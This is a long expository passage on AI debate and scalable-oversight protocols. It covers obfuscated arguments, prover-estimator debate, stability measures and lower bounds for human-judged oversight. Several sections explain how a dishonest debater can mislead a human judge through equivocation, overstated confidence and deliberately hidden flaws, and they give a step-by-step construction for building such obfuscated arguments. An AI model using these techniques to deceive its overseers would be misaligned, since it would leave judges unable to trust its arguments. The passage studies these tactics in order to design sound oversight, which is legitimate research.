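Chen and colleagues ask whether competition is needed. They doubt that debate's assumptions are realistic, namely that the two models are equally able, that training gives them the right incentives and that one of them tells the truth. But they cannot replace Bob in every case. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove that no short proof system with a single prover can handle all computations that query a random oracle, even if it only has to resist liars with limited computing power. As in the odd-or-even problem, the judge would have to check every oracle answer if any one could change the result.

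Chen and colleagues assume that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. In their most efficient protocol for this case, Alice first commits to a complete list of queries and answers by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of it. She then gives a cryptographic proof that the computation outputs yes if the answers on her list are right. This proof needs no human judgement because it takes the answers as given. Finally, the judge picks 2/ε entries at random, Alice reveals them, and people check them.

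With ε at 1 per cent, people check 200 entries. If more than 1 per cent of the list is wrong, the chance that all 200 are right is at most 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. Checking 1,375 entries would lower this to one in a million. The number of checks is the same whether the full list has ten thousand entries or ten billion. Without Bob, a robust computation therefore needs hundreds of human judgements instead of one, but nobody has to train an honest opponent.

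The guarantee holds only against a dishonest Alice who cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but it needs more rounds and more judgements when some queries depend on the answers to others.

Another of their protocols needs only one query if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The judge can then ask for its value at 7 or 5, as the proof of IP = PSPACE requires. They show how to put a database into this form, but no one knows of such a form for human judgement. They leave open which real oversight tasks are robust enough for their protocols, and what to do when the judge has no description of the computation.

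### Someone has to write the argument out

The doubly-efficient protocols also need such a description, and Alice has to carry out every step of it. In the cross-examination protocol, she writes down an argument that people could check in full if they had the time, and Bob only saves them from having to. A polynomial-time judge could run the same program without any debaters, but would need up to T human judgements. When such a description already exists, the debaters therefore reduce the human work but don't enlarge the class of problems that the judge can settle.

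The theory therefore no longer covers exponentially large trees. To count the primes of up to 100 bits by this method, Alice would have to test about 10^30 numbers. The original debate had only 100 rounds because both sides already knew every count.

Many useful answers may have no full argument of feasible length. A model might judge a drug trial well because it has absorbed patterns from millions of papers, and an argument that people could follow might have to go through those papers one by one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the reply that human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, and that on a common assumption in computer science each can simulate the other with only a polynomial slowdown. But even a polynomial slowdown can make the argument too long to write out. If the model takes a million steps and the human version takes the cube of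 that, Alice has to write out 10^18 steps, which would take about 32 years at a billion steps per second.

The protocols also require the debaters to predict human judgement almost perfectly. Suppose an honest Alice writes out 10,000 predicted judgements, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being right. She will make about ten mistakes, and Bob needs to find only one of them to win, even if none affects her conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether approximate knowledge of human judgement would be enough.

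To use the large tree again, the debaters would have to follow a single path through it without writing out the rest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed prover-estimator debate so that debaters with limited computing power could do this, but they first had to deal with arguments whose flaw neither debater can find.

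## Obfuscated arguments: a flaw exists but nobody can find it

Barnes and colleagues encountered such arguments at OpenAI in late 2019 and 2020, while testing debate with people. In each debate, two people who understood a physics puzzle argued before a judge who didn't. One was honest and defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

Most of the puzzles came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short questions that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same amount. The researchers dropped a question about slinkies because videos showed what happens but nobody on the team could explain why.

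At first, debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, judged the result. The workers rushed, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. Even these judges did not reliably find the right answer. The team then aimed for rules under which judges would be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes.

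### Equivocation and the rules against it

Under the new rules, each debater made two to four claims per round, in a total of 250 characters, and the next round dealt with one disputed claim. Statements this short can easily be ambiguous, and dishonest debaters exploited this. One argued that when the air escapes from the ice, "the iceberg" sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill, because the air no longer displaces any water. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater switched to whichever meaning avoided the latest objection, a trick called equivocation.

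Cross-examining copies of the debater stops this trick, but human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes. The debaters could rewind the debate to the ambiguous phrase, or a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer the question.

Barnes and Christiano describe further rules that dealt with other tricks. Dishonest debaters could stall by steering the debate to irrelevant points, so the rules deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic. An honest debater regained those points on reaching a real mistake. Debaters could also overstate their confidence. If a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true and a debater says 99.99 per cent, that debater looks better 98 times in 100. The new scoring rule deducted enough in the other two cases that exaggerating lowered a debater's score on average.

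In August 2020, Barnes asked for volunteers skilled at argument and deception to play the dishonest side (*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*). Judges now had five minutes to read the final round. To qualify, they had to answer all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the puzzles would still be hard for them.

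None of these rules helped against an argument that Barnes had already found while playing both sides of a debate. The question was which of two pipes squirts water farther. She knew that without friction both must squirt equally far, because otherwise you could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, seemed to show that the pressure was higher in one pipe, and higher pressure makes water squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she could not say which step was wrong.

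The judge could have decided that the perpetual motion point was more convincing, but that would have meant weighing two large arguments against each other. Debate is supposed to let the judge check one small claim instead.

### A composite number with no visible factors

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano introduced the term "obfuscated argument" for an argument known to contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. Their simplest example uses prime numbers.

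It's often easy to show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding any of its factors. If an odd number p is prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can run this kind of test on a number with hundreds of digits in a fraction of a second, but finding the factors can be hopeless.

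RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the range from 2 up to its square root into a million intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. The smaller of the two primes lies in one of the intervals, so exactly one of her million claims is false. She sets the boundaries so that, as far as anyone can tell, the factor is equally likely to be in any interval.

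Bob has run the test and knows that Alice is wrong, but he has to name an interval. If he could always name the right one, he could divide it into a million parts and choose again, and after about 52 choices he would have factored the number.

Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, and she doesn't need to. Cross-examination fails because her copies all answer "no factor" for every interval. Seeing her internal activations also wouldn't help Bob.

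When Bob presents the test and a proof that it works, Alice can make the same kind of complaint he did and reply that the proof contains a mistake she can't find. The judge could probably reject this reply, because the proof is short and finding a mistake in it should be far easier than factoring RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano therefore do not expect this example to make a real debate fail. They worry about subjects where the judge has no idea how hard a mistake should be to find, and point out that mathematicians have believed some wrong proofs for years.

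### How to hide a flaw from yourself

Alice can build an obfuscated argument for any false claim F, using statements that neither debater can settle. She picks a statement A with an even chance of being true and makes two claims, "A" and "A implies F". An "implies" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, the second claim is false if A is true, and the first claim is false if A is false.

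She can then split each claim P by picking a new statement D and claiming "D implies P" and "(D implies P) implies P". If P is true, both new claims are true. If P is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on whether D is true. If she uses B to split the first claim and C to split the second, she gets four claims.

| If | The only false claim is |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B implies A |
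| A is false and B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
| A is true and C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

Each of the four claims has a 1 in 4 chance of being the false one. Each new level halves Bob's chance of reaching the false claim, and after 20 levels it is one of 1,048,576 claims.

Ordinary arguments need a less artificial version. Alice picks a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. It should probably be true if her answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports her answer, then defends each of those two claims in the same way. Eventually she either has only true claims left to defend or is allowed to assume enough false ones to reach any conclusion she likes.

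A debater can also hide a false total with only rough estimates of its parts. In the debate about primes below 32, Bob knew the true count for each half. Suppose instead that both debaters know the overall total but can only estimate the parts, and that Alice overstates the total by 1,000. She estimates both halves and adds about 500 to each, so neither looks more suspicious. Bob has to pick one at random, and each pick roughly halves the excess in his part of the range. After ten rounds, about one error remains there. After 20, the chance that any error remains is roughly 1 in 1,000.

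Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they studied. They published trees for several, including questions about an iceberg and a ball on a string. At the early branches, nobody could see which half contained the mistake, and finding it seemed to require checking every claim.

The evidence is thinner than later accounts suggest. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation emerged naturally in these experiments and is a likely outcome in some settings. But Barnes said in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast that her team had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. They had written some of these arguments, reviewed them and judged that a practised debater could produce them. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

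### Why the judge cannot just reject long arguments

Suppose an argument has a million steps and either all of them are right or exactly one is wrong. If one is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. If the judge starts out thinking both cases equally likely and finds no mistake in those 100 steps, the chance that the argument is sound rises from 50 per cent to only 50.0025 per cent. To have an even chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check half a million steps.

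The debaters' statements don't help either, because in both cases Alice says that the argument is sound and Bob says that it probably contains a flaw he can't locate. If the judge accepts every argument in which Bob can't point to a flaw, she will accept obfuscated ones, but if she rejects them all, she will also reject sound ones, because a dishonest Bob can make the same complaint about any argument too long to check.

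Honest arguments can easily be that long. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for honest answers to their physics puzzles. A tree less than half expanded already had around 30 claims, and a mistake in any one of many of those claims could ruin the conclusion. At the leaves, the debaters disagreed most over a claim that one was about 100 per cent sure of and the other 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

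An honest physicist might notice that Alice's argument is needlessly messy. A reader of the post suggested that Bob could start a debate about that, and Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step. But Bob's judgment may rest on long experience with similar problems, which he can't lay out in a debate.

### What happens to the theorem

The theorem about PSPACE is still true. It assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can factor RSA-2048 and name the false interval. But it no longer gives us a reason to expect honesty to win when the debaters have equal but limited power, because factoring is infeasible for both and only Bob has to do it.

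Irving and others had raised the general problem that optimal play can require too much computation years before. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that models would get around it by finding clever representations of a question, which a debate could unpack one piece at a time. They learned from the human debates that a dishonest debater may be able to create the difficulty on purpose, even when the original question is easy.

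Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. This class is much like NP, except that the judge may toss coins while checking the witness and needs to be right only with high probability. The whole argument then has to be short enough to write down, and doubly-efficient debate works under this restriction. They also note that if there is enough computing power to check the whole argument, a model trained to imitate a human checker could read both sides' complete arguments without any elaborate debate.

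### The same problem in amplification

A person using amplification can also split a question into parts that the model cannot answer, although there is no Bob who must find a flaw. Suppose the person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime and asks the model whether each of the million intervals contains a factor. A model that always answers "no factor" is right 999,999 times, so its training would show almost no errors. The person combines the answers with an AND and wrongly concludes that the number is prime.

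In the comments on the 2020 post, Barnes called such a decomposition the equivalent of an obfuscated argument. From the top of the tree, it can look the same as one that leads to a right answer, and telling them apart may require unpacking the whole tree. Bad splits should be less common in amplification than in debate, because nobody in amplification gains from them as a dishonest Alice would. But they can still happen by accident, or because training has favoured splits that produce convincing answers.

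### Attempts at a fix

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), Brown-Cohen and Irving added a black box representing what the model knows to their theory, which already had one representing human judgement. Either box may answer "I don't know". The model's box can answer everything that people can, and more.

Suppose Alice's argument takes 1,000 steps in the model's own terms, and each step would take another 1,000 to justify to a person, so the full argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out the first 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and Alice writes out the 1,000 steps that justify it, for a total of only 2,000. This works if Bob knows which step to dispute. If the model's box returns "I don't know" for every step, Alice can invent the answers, and Bob may have to go through the full million.

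Brown-Cohen and Irving wanted to let Bob show that Alice was only pretending to know. In the RSA-2048 example, he can choose two large primes, multiply them and ask a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor of the product. Because he chose the primes, he can prove the copy wrong if it answers "no factor" for an interval that contains one. Brown-Cohen and Irving call Bob's hidden knowledge of the factors a trapdoor.

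Bob must be able to plant an answer, and Alice must be unable to tell his question from a real one. Brown-Cohen and Irving found problems where he can't plant an answer. With a cryptographic hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from an output to an input. If the question is whether some input gives a chosen output, Bob can pick an input, compute its output and ask about that output. But if every question uses the same fixed output, such as all zeros, he would have to find a matching input first, which is as hard for him as for Alice.

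They also considered restricting which problems may come up. If the questions "is there an answer that passes this check?" and "is there an answer that fails it?" always came up about equally often, Bob could pick any candidate answer, see whether it passes, and ask the matching question. However, the debaters would then have to deal with problems that are far too hard. For example, a computer can quickly decide whether a network has a route between two points of at most a given length, but no efficient method is known for the reversed question, whether it has a route longer than that which visits no point twice.

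A reader pointed out that Alice's copy could more simply answer "I don't know". That answer would count against Alice only if Bob's question were provably about as hard as hers. One of the researchers replied that they did not know how to state this similarity in difficulty usefully.

Another possibility is to give Bob more computing power. If Alice merely stopped looking too early, Bob may find what she missed by searching longer, and the judge can see whether the verdict depends on who gets more time. This doesn't work for RSA-2048, where Bob would need vastly more power to find anything.

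Barnes and Christiano also proposed a method outside debate, called imitative generalisation, for knowledge that comes from experience, such as the physicist's sense that an approach is messy. A computer searches for written rules that let people answer known cases correctly, and people also judge how plausible the rules are. If most photographs of huskies show snow, a network may learn to identify huskies by the snow, but people would prefer a rule about grey, fluffy, wolf-like dogs. For harder subjects, the rules would be too long to read. Barnes told AXRP that she knew of no version that seemed likely to work, because nobody had found a form of rules that people can understand and that computers can improve as easily as they improve a neural network.

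Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described the problem as an open area of research. But Barnes and Christiano had noticed in 2020 that random checks are enough when an argument can fail only if many of its steps are wrong. Chen and colleagues' protocols for robust computations rely on the same fact, as do later debate protocols, which require arguments that small errors cannot overturn.

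## Stable decompositions: arguments that do not hang on a single step

An obfuscated argument works because one false step, hidden among a million true ones, is enough to overturn the conclusion. Many arguments are less fragile. Suppose Alice claims that caffeine improves learning because most of the 99 published studies support it. The aggregator is a majority vote, so the claim needs at least 50 supporting studies, and Alice says there are 66. If the claim is false, there are at most 49, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66, or roughly a quarter.

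Bob doesn't have to know which of the 66 are wrong. He picks one at random, a person checks it, and he catches Alice about one time in four. She can't hide the error as she could with the factors of RSA-2048, because the claim is false only if there are many errors.

If she says instead that 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, a single error among those 50 is enough to change the outcome, and a random check finds it only one time in 50. With an AND over q parts, all supposedly true, a random check finds a single error one time in q. The number ρ measures this fragility. In these examples, ρ is the number of parts Alice counts in her favour divided by the smallest number of errors that would overturn her claim.

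| Rule for 99 parts | Parts Alice says are true | Errors needed to overturn the claim | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must be true (AND) | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| Majority | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Majority | 66 | 17 | 3.9, or about 4 |
| Majority | 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| One must be true (OR) | 99 | 99 | 1 |

Arguing about an AND takes a lot of work only for the side that says it is true. If Alice claims that an AND is false, she can name one false part for Bob to check, so ρ is 1. In code review, arguing that a pull request has a bug therefore takes much less work than arguing that it has none.

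### Fractional block sensitivity

Votes and ANDs treat all their parts alike, which most arguments don't. The general definition of ρ comes from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. Let f be the aggregator and z the list of q answers that Alice gives. A set B of parts is a sensitive block if changing every answer in B changes f(z). Now give each sensitive block a weight w_B of zero or more, so that for every single part, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity of f at z is the largest total weight that this rule allows:

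ρ = max Σ w_B, provided that Σ w_B over the blocks containing part i is at most 1, for every i.

In an AND of q true parts, each part is a sensitive block by itself and can have weight 1, so the total weight is q.

A second way to calculate ρ also gives Bob a strategy. It assigns each part i a weight t_i ≥ 0, choosing the weights with the smallest sum for which every sensitive block has total weight at least 1. By linear programming duality, this sum equals ρ. Bob picks part i with probability t_i/ρ. Any set of errors that makes Alice's claim false is a sensitive block, so its weight is at least 1 and Bob picks one of its parts with probability at least 1/ρ.

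Suppose a pull request is ready to merge if a database update has already run and most of 99 tests are sound. Alice says that the update has run and that 66 tests are sound. Bob gives the update a weight of 1 and each of the 66 tests a weight of 1/17, which makes ρ about 4.9. He therefore checks the update about one time in five. If he had picked one of the 67 parts uniformly at random, he would have found a missing update only one time in 67.

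### Stability, and the error in its first definition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues needed a measure of how far doubts about the parts of an argument can add up to doubt about the whole. They call a decomposition ρ-stable if, whenever the belief about each part has a probability of at most ε of differing from the right answer, the aggregator applied to those beliefs gives the wrong result with probability at most ρ × ε.

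This is the same maximisation problem as for fractional block sensitivity, scaled by ε. Let v_B be the probability, under these beliefs, that the parts in B are wrong and all the others are right. For each part, the v_B of the blocks containing it add up to at most ε. The probability of a wrong result is the sum of v_B over the sensitive blocks. Dividing both sums by ε puts v_B/ε in place of w_B.

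The errors may be correlated under these beliefs, and the first version of the theory, from June 2025, handled this incorrectly. It considered only beliefs in which each probability was off by at most ε *given the answers to the earlier parts*, which is close to treating the errors as independent. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors, found the mistake and fixed it in a July 2026 revision, whose definition limits the overall probability of error for each part.

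The caffeine example shows how much it matters whether errors are independent. If each of the 66 supporting studies independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that 17 or more are wrong, enough to make the conclusion wrong, is below 1 in 10^18. If instead all the studies are right 96.1 per cent of the time and a random group of 17 is wrong the other 3.9 per cent, each study still has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is wrong 3.9 per cent of the time.

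The first version therefore allowed the assumption that errors shrink up the tree, but the corrected definition does not guarantee this. If all the parts are wrong together with probability ε, most conclusions will also be wrong with probability ε. A useful ρ is therefore at least 1, so at best errors stay the same size from one level to the next.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the original debate, Bob has to choose the false sub-claim, and obfuscation makes this impossible. In prover-estimator debate, he only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice, the prover, then has to show where his estimates are wrong. Bob is in much the same position as a code reviewer who often can't find a bug by reading, but has a fair idea of where bugs are likely and can ask for more tests there.

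The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob estimates the sub-claims. He may link his estimates, for example by saying that exactly one of ten sub-claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the one.
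4. A random draw from Bob's estimates gives an answer to every sub-claim, and the aggregator combines these answers. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that one.
6. At a leaf, a person gives the answer. Alice gains or loses the distance between that answer and Bob's estimate, depending on whether she named the right direction.

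Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so a leaf has weight 1, the split just above it has weight 1/ρ, and the split at the top of a tree of depth d has weight 1/ρ^d. At the start, the protocol also draws a yes or no from Bob's opening estimate, and Alice earns a small reward, with weight 1/ρ^(d+1), if the draw matches her answer.

Suppose the claim about caffeine is true, Alice is honest, ρ is 4, and there is only one split. The weights are then 1/16 at the start, 1/4 for the split and 1 for the leaf. The table shows what Alice earns on average against three versions of Bob.

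| Bob's estimates | Start | Split | Leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the claim, and the truth about every study | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 20% for the claim, then the truth about every study | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| 20% for the claim, then false estimates to match | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |

In the second row, Bob contradicts himself, and Alice gains 0.2, a quarter of the gap between 20 and 100 per cent. In the third, he stays consistent by doubting the studies as well. Because ρ is 4, he must give at least one true study a 20 per cent chance of being wrong to make the majority fail 80 per cent of the time. Alice picks that study, a person confirms it, and she gains 0.2. In both cases Bob saves 0.05 at the start and loses 0.2 later. With more levels he can delay the loss, but the stakes grow, so he can't profit by waiting.

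If the argument had been an AND of 99 studies, with the stakes still set for a ρ of 4, Bob could have assigned each study a much smaller chance of error. A chance of 0.8 per cent per study would be enough to make the AND fail 80 per cent of the time. Alice would then earn only about 0.008 at the leaf and 0.02 in all, a third of what she would earn against an honest Bob. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument.

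### When neither side can find the flaw

Now suppose Alice's claim is false. She splits it into ten sub-claims joined by an AND, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero. He says that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, because an AND is false if any of its parts is false.

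Alice has to pick a sub-claim and say which way Bob is wrong. If she says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero. She also earns nothing at the start, because Bob's opening estimate never produces a yes, so she would have done better to answer no. When nobody can find the flaw, Alice now loses, whereas in the original debate Bob did.

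In general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for questions where both a yes and a no have an argument that people could check with polynomial effort:

- **Completeness.** If Alice has a ρ-stable decomposition and can answer every sub-claim in it, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her average earnings to at most (the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η can be as small as we like if Bob does enough work.

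Only completeness requires stability. If Alice has only fragile arguments, she loses even when she is right, but she can't use a fragile argument to profit from a lie. Trainers can tell from Alice's average earnings whether training has worked, because the average falls below the honest level if she often lies or lacks stable arguments.

Bob's work is the weak part. The proof gives him a circuit of size proportional to

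q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

in which every gate may consult Alice's model. The factor 2^(3q) arises because linked estimates for q sub-claims have to cover all 2^q combinations of answers. For 99 sub-claims this factor is about 10^89, so the theorem gives no usable Bob for the caffeine example. It needs a small, fixed width. With nine sub-claims, 2^(3q) is 134 million. And η has to be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), or it will swamp the reward for honesty. With ρ = 3 and a depth of 5, this contributes another factor of at least 530,000. These are upper limits from a general recipe, and Bob might need far less work on a particular kind of question.

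The recipe also can't be carried out. It starts with a Bob who considers all answers equally likely, looks for a test Alice could use to tell his estimates from the truth, corrects him, and repeats until no such test is left. Every correction requires knowing the truth, which would take exponential time to compute. The proof shows only that a fairly small Bob exists, so training has to find him some other way.

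Bob's strategy is also specific to one particular Alice, so he may have to change it when she changes hers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so Alice may still lie successfully on a small share of them.

### Barnes's objection

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the first version of the protocol on the Alignment Forum. In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that split questions recursively. She also found the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading.

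Barnes did not think prover-estimator debate solved the examples in her original post. She had asked how to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are equally long and fragile, and the protocol rejects both. In her view, soundness had never been the hard part, because a judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. As she read the stability condition, it excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right.

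Jacob Pfau of UK AISI suggested that many people who knew about obfuscated arguments might not have seen the problem this way, in which case the result should change their minds considerably. Irving agreed with Barnes's comment.

I think Barnes is right about what the theorem leaves open. The 2026 correction doesn't help the honest side either. It allows an AND of q parts in principle, with ρ = q, but the reward for honesty then shrinks by a factor of q at every level. But it was not obvious before this work that Bob could win against an obfuscated argument by stating sensible doubts. When a stable argument is available, Alice also has a reason to use it.

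Much therefore depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Barnes saw two ways this might turn out well. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to build for an arbitrary claim or because debaters can usually support what they know with short, stable arguments. She thought the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better by looking for independent lines of evidence. Second, if obfuscated arguments are not rare, someone would have to design a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know where to look if there were a flaw. Mathematicians often would, because they understand the concepts in a proposed lemma well enough to reject it quickly, whereas nobody has a similar intuition about which interval contains a factor of a large number.

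Brown-Cohen and Irving hope to rely on independent evidence. If every judgement at the bottom of an argument has enough separate pieces of support, a majority vote over them can be right even if some of them are wrong. John von Neumann used the same idea in the 1950s to build reliable machines out of unreliable parts. But somebody has to know that the pieces are separate. Three studies that used the same faulty questionnaire should count as one piece of support, and a judge who sees only their conclusions can't tell that they share it.

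For some questions, it is hard to say what would count as independent evidence. Pfau gives the example of whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when the debaters have seen the proof and the judge has not. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater has to argue from what mathematicians find natural, and it is unclear how to divide that argument into parts that could fail independently.

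People also disagree about whether it is reasonable to require stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that we should distrust any conclusion that combines many rough human judgements and would change if one of them did. Scientists who pool studies already test for this by dropping each study in turn and checking whether the result holds. The argument is convincing for evidence about caffeine, but less so for a payment system, which may have 60 functions that all have to be right, and where each claim about a function is fairly precise.

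### Bob samples a part

In 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Bob no longer has to estimate anything. At each level:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and states an answer to each. The aggregator must turn these answers into the answer she gave before, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of the aggregator at her answers. If it is above an agreed limit ρ, she loses.
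3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using the weights t_i, and the debate continues with that one.

After d levels, a person checks the leaf they have reached. Alice wins if her answer to it is right.

An honest Alice never loses if she can find a decomposition within the limit and answer all the sub-claims it produces. If her answer to the main question is false, she loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), however she plays. The proof proceeds one level at a time.

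Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false. Let B be the set of sub-claims that she has answered wrongly. If B were empty, all her answers would be right, and the aggregator would have returned the right answer to the claim instead of her false one. So B contains at least one sub-claim. Changing her answers in B gives the right answer to every sub-claim, which changes the result from her false answer to the true one. B is therefore a sensitive block, and its weights t_i add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, because she passed the check in step 2. Bob's choice therefore falls in B with probability at least

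1/ρ.

When it does, Alice also has to defend a false answer at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. With probability at least (1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d), the error survives all d levels and the person at the leaf sees it. If Alice breaks a rule on the way down, she loses sooner.

The proof requires Bob to understand only how the argument fits together. He doesn't need to know which answers are wrong, whereas in the debate about counting primes he had to know which of two counts was false.

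Bob's strategy is the same against every Alice, so he doesn't have to keep adapting to her. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question rather than on average. This should make training easier than it is for prover-estimator debate. But as in that protocol, an honest Alice whose only argument rests on 50 studies out of 99 still loses once Bob does his calculation.

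### Five levels of 99 studies

Suppose a tree has width 99 and depth 5, each claim is decided by a majority vote of its 99 sub-claims, and Alice always says that 66 of them are true. This tree has 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, leaves, almost as many as the tree of width 10 and depth 10.

With ρ rounded up to 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 4^5 = 1,024 chance of catching a false claim. Repeating the debate 1,024 times raises the chance to about 63 per cent, and about 4,700 repetitions raise it to 99 per cent. Each debate ends with one human judgement, so at a minute each, 4,700 debates would take the judges about 79 hours, or two working weeks. Alice has to state 99 answers at each of five levels, which is 495 per debate and about 2.3 million over all 4,700.

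The new protocol needs more human judgements than doubly-efficient debate, but much less work from the debaters. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement for the same tree, but the debaters would have to write out all 9.5 billion leaves.

With a repetition rate of 1 in 1,024, an honest Alice must also be wrong far less often than ρ^(−d) to be distinguishable from a liar. The rules treat a single lost debate as proof that her claim was false, and if she wrongly predicts the human judgement at one leaf in 1,000, she will lose about as often as the liar does.

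### Why a better protocol would have to open the black box

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black-box oracle. This holds even if an honest Bob and the judge work together as one checker, who can see the entire tree and talk to Alice as much as they like. Li and colleagues count every question this checker puts to the oracle, including Bob's. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict their result, because its count of one human judgement leaves out the answers Bob has to work out for himself.

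For example, if a checker asks about ten leaves of an AND of 99 true leaves, at least one leaf has at most a 10/99 chance of being checked. If only that leaf were false, the AND would be false too, but about 90 per cent of the time the checker would see the same answers and give the same verdict.

For other aggregators, the proof changes a whole sensitive block instead of one leaf. It chooses the block at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights w_B from the first definition. These weights sum to ρ, and the weights of the blocks containing any given part sum to at most 1, so the chosen block contains that part with probability at most 1/ρ. There must therefore be at least one block that the checker rarely looks at. In a tree, the proof picks such a block at the root, then one inside each sub-claim in that block, and so on down to the leaves. Each level multiplies the checker's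 chance of noticing the change by at most 1/ρ, so after m questions the checker has noticed it with probability at most m/ρ^d.

A checker who is right with probability 99 per cent in both cases must therefore ask at least 0.98 × ρ^d questions. For the tree of studies, taking ρ as exactly 4, this is about 1,000 questions, compared with the 4,700 judgements the protocol uses. The bound assumes that every leaf contains a different question. If all 99 leaves of an AND contained the same question, a single answer would settle them all.

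The same analysis applies to earlier results about computations that tolerate errors. In the robust computations of Chen, Kalai and Xi, the output stays the same if at most 1 per cent of the oracle's answers are wrong. Giving every answer the same weight then shows that ρ is at most 100 for the whole computation. Fractional block sensitivity can be lower, because Bob can look more often at the parts that matter most.

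### Long chains of AND save nothing

The saving comes from the gap between ρ and q, but the most common way of splitting a computation has no gap. The halving debate splits the claim that a transcript is right into two claims, that its first half is right and that its second half is right. This is an AND of two parts, so ρ = q = 2. A transcript of 2^30 steps needs 30 halvings, and Bob's chance of reaching the incorrect step is only 1 in 2^30, the same as if he picked a step at random. Making the tree wider and shallower doesn't help, because an AND of q parts has ρ = q, so ρ^d always equals the number of leaves.

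Even a stable argument has to be shallow. In the theory, the depth usually grows with the logarithm of n, the length of the question. If the depth is log₂(n), a tree of width 99 has about n^6.6 leaves, and a ρ of 4 reduces the number of repetitions to about n². At n = 1,000, that is about a million repetitions, compared with roughly 8 × 10^19 leaves. The saving is very large in practice but only polynomial, because the whole tree was already of polynomial size.

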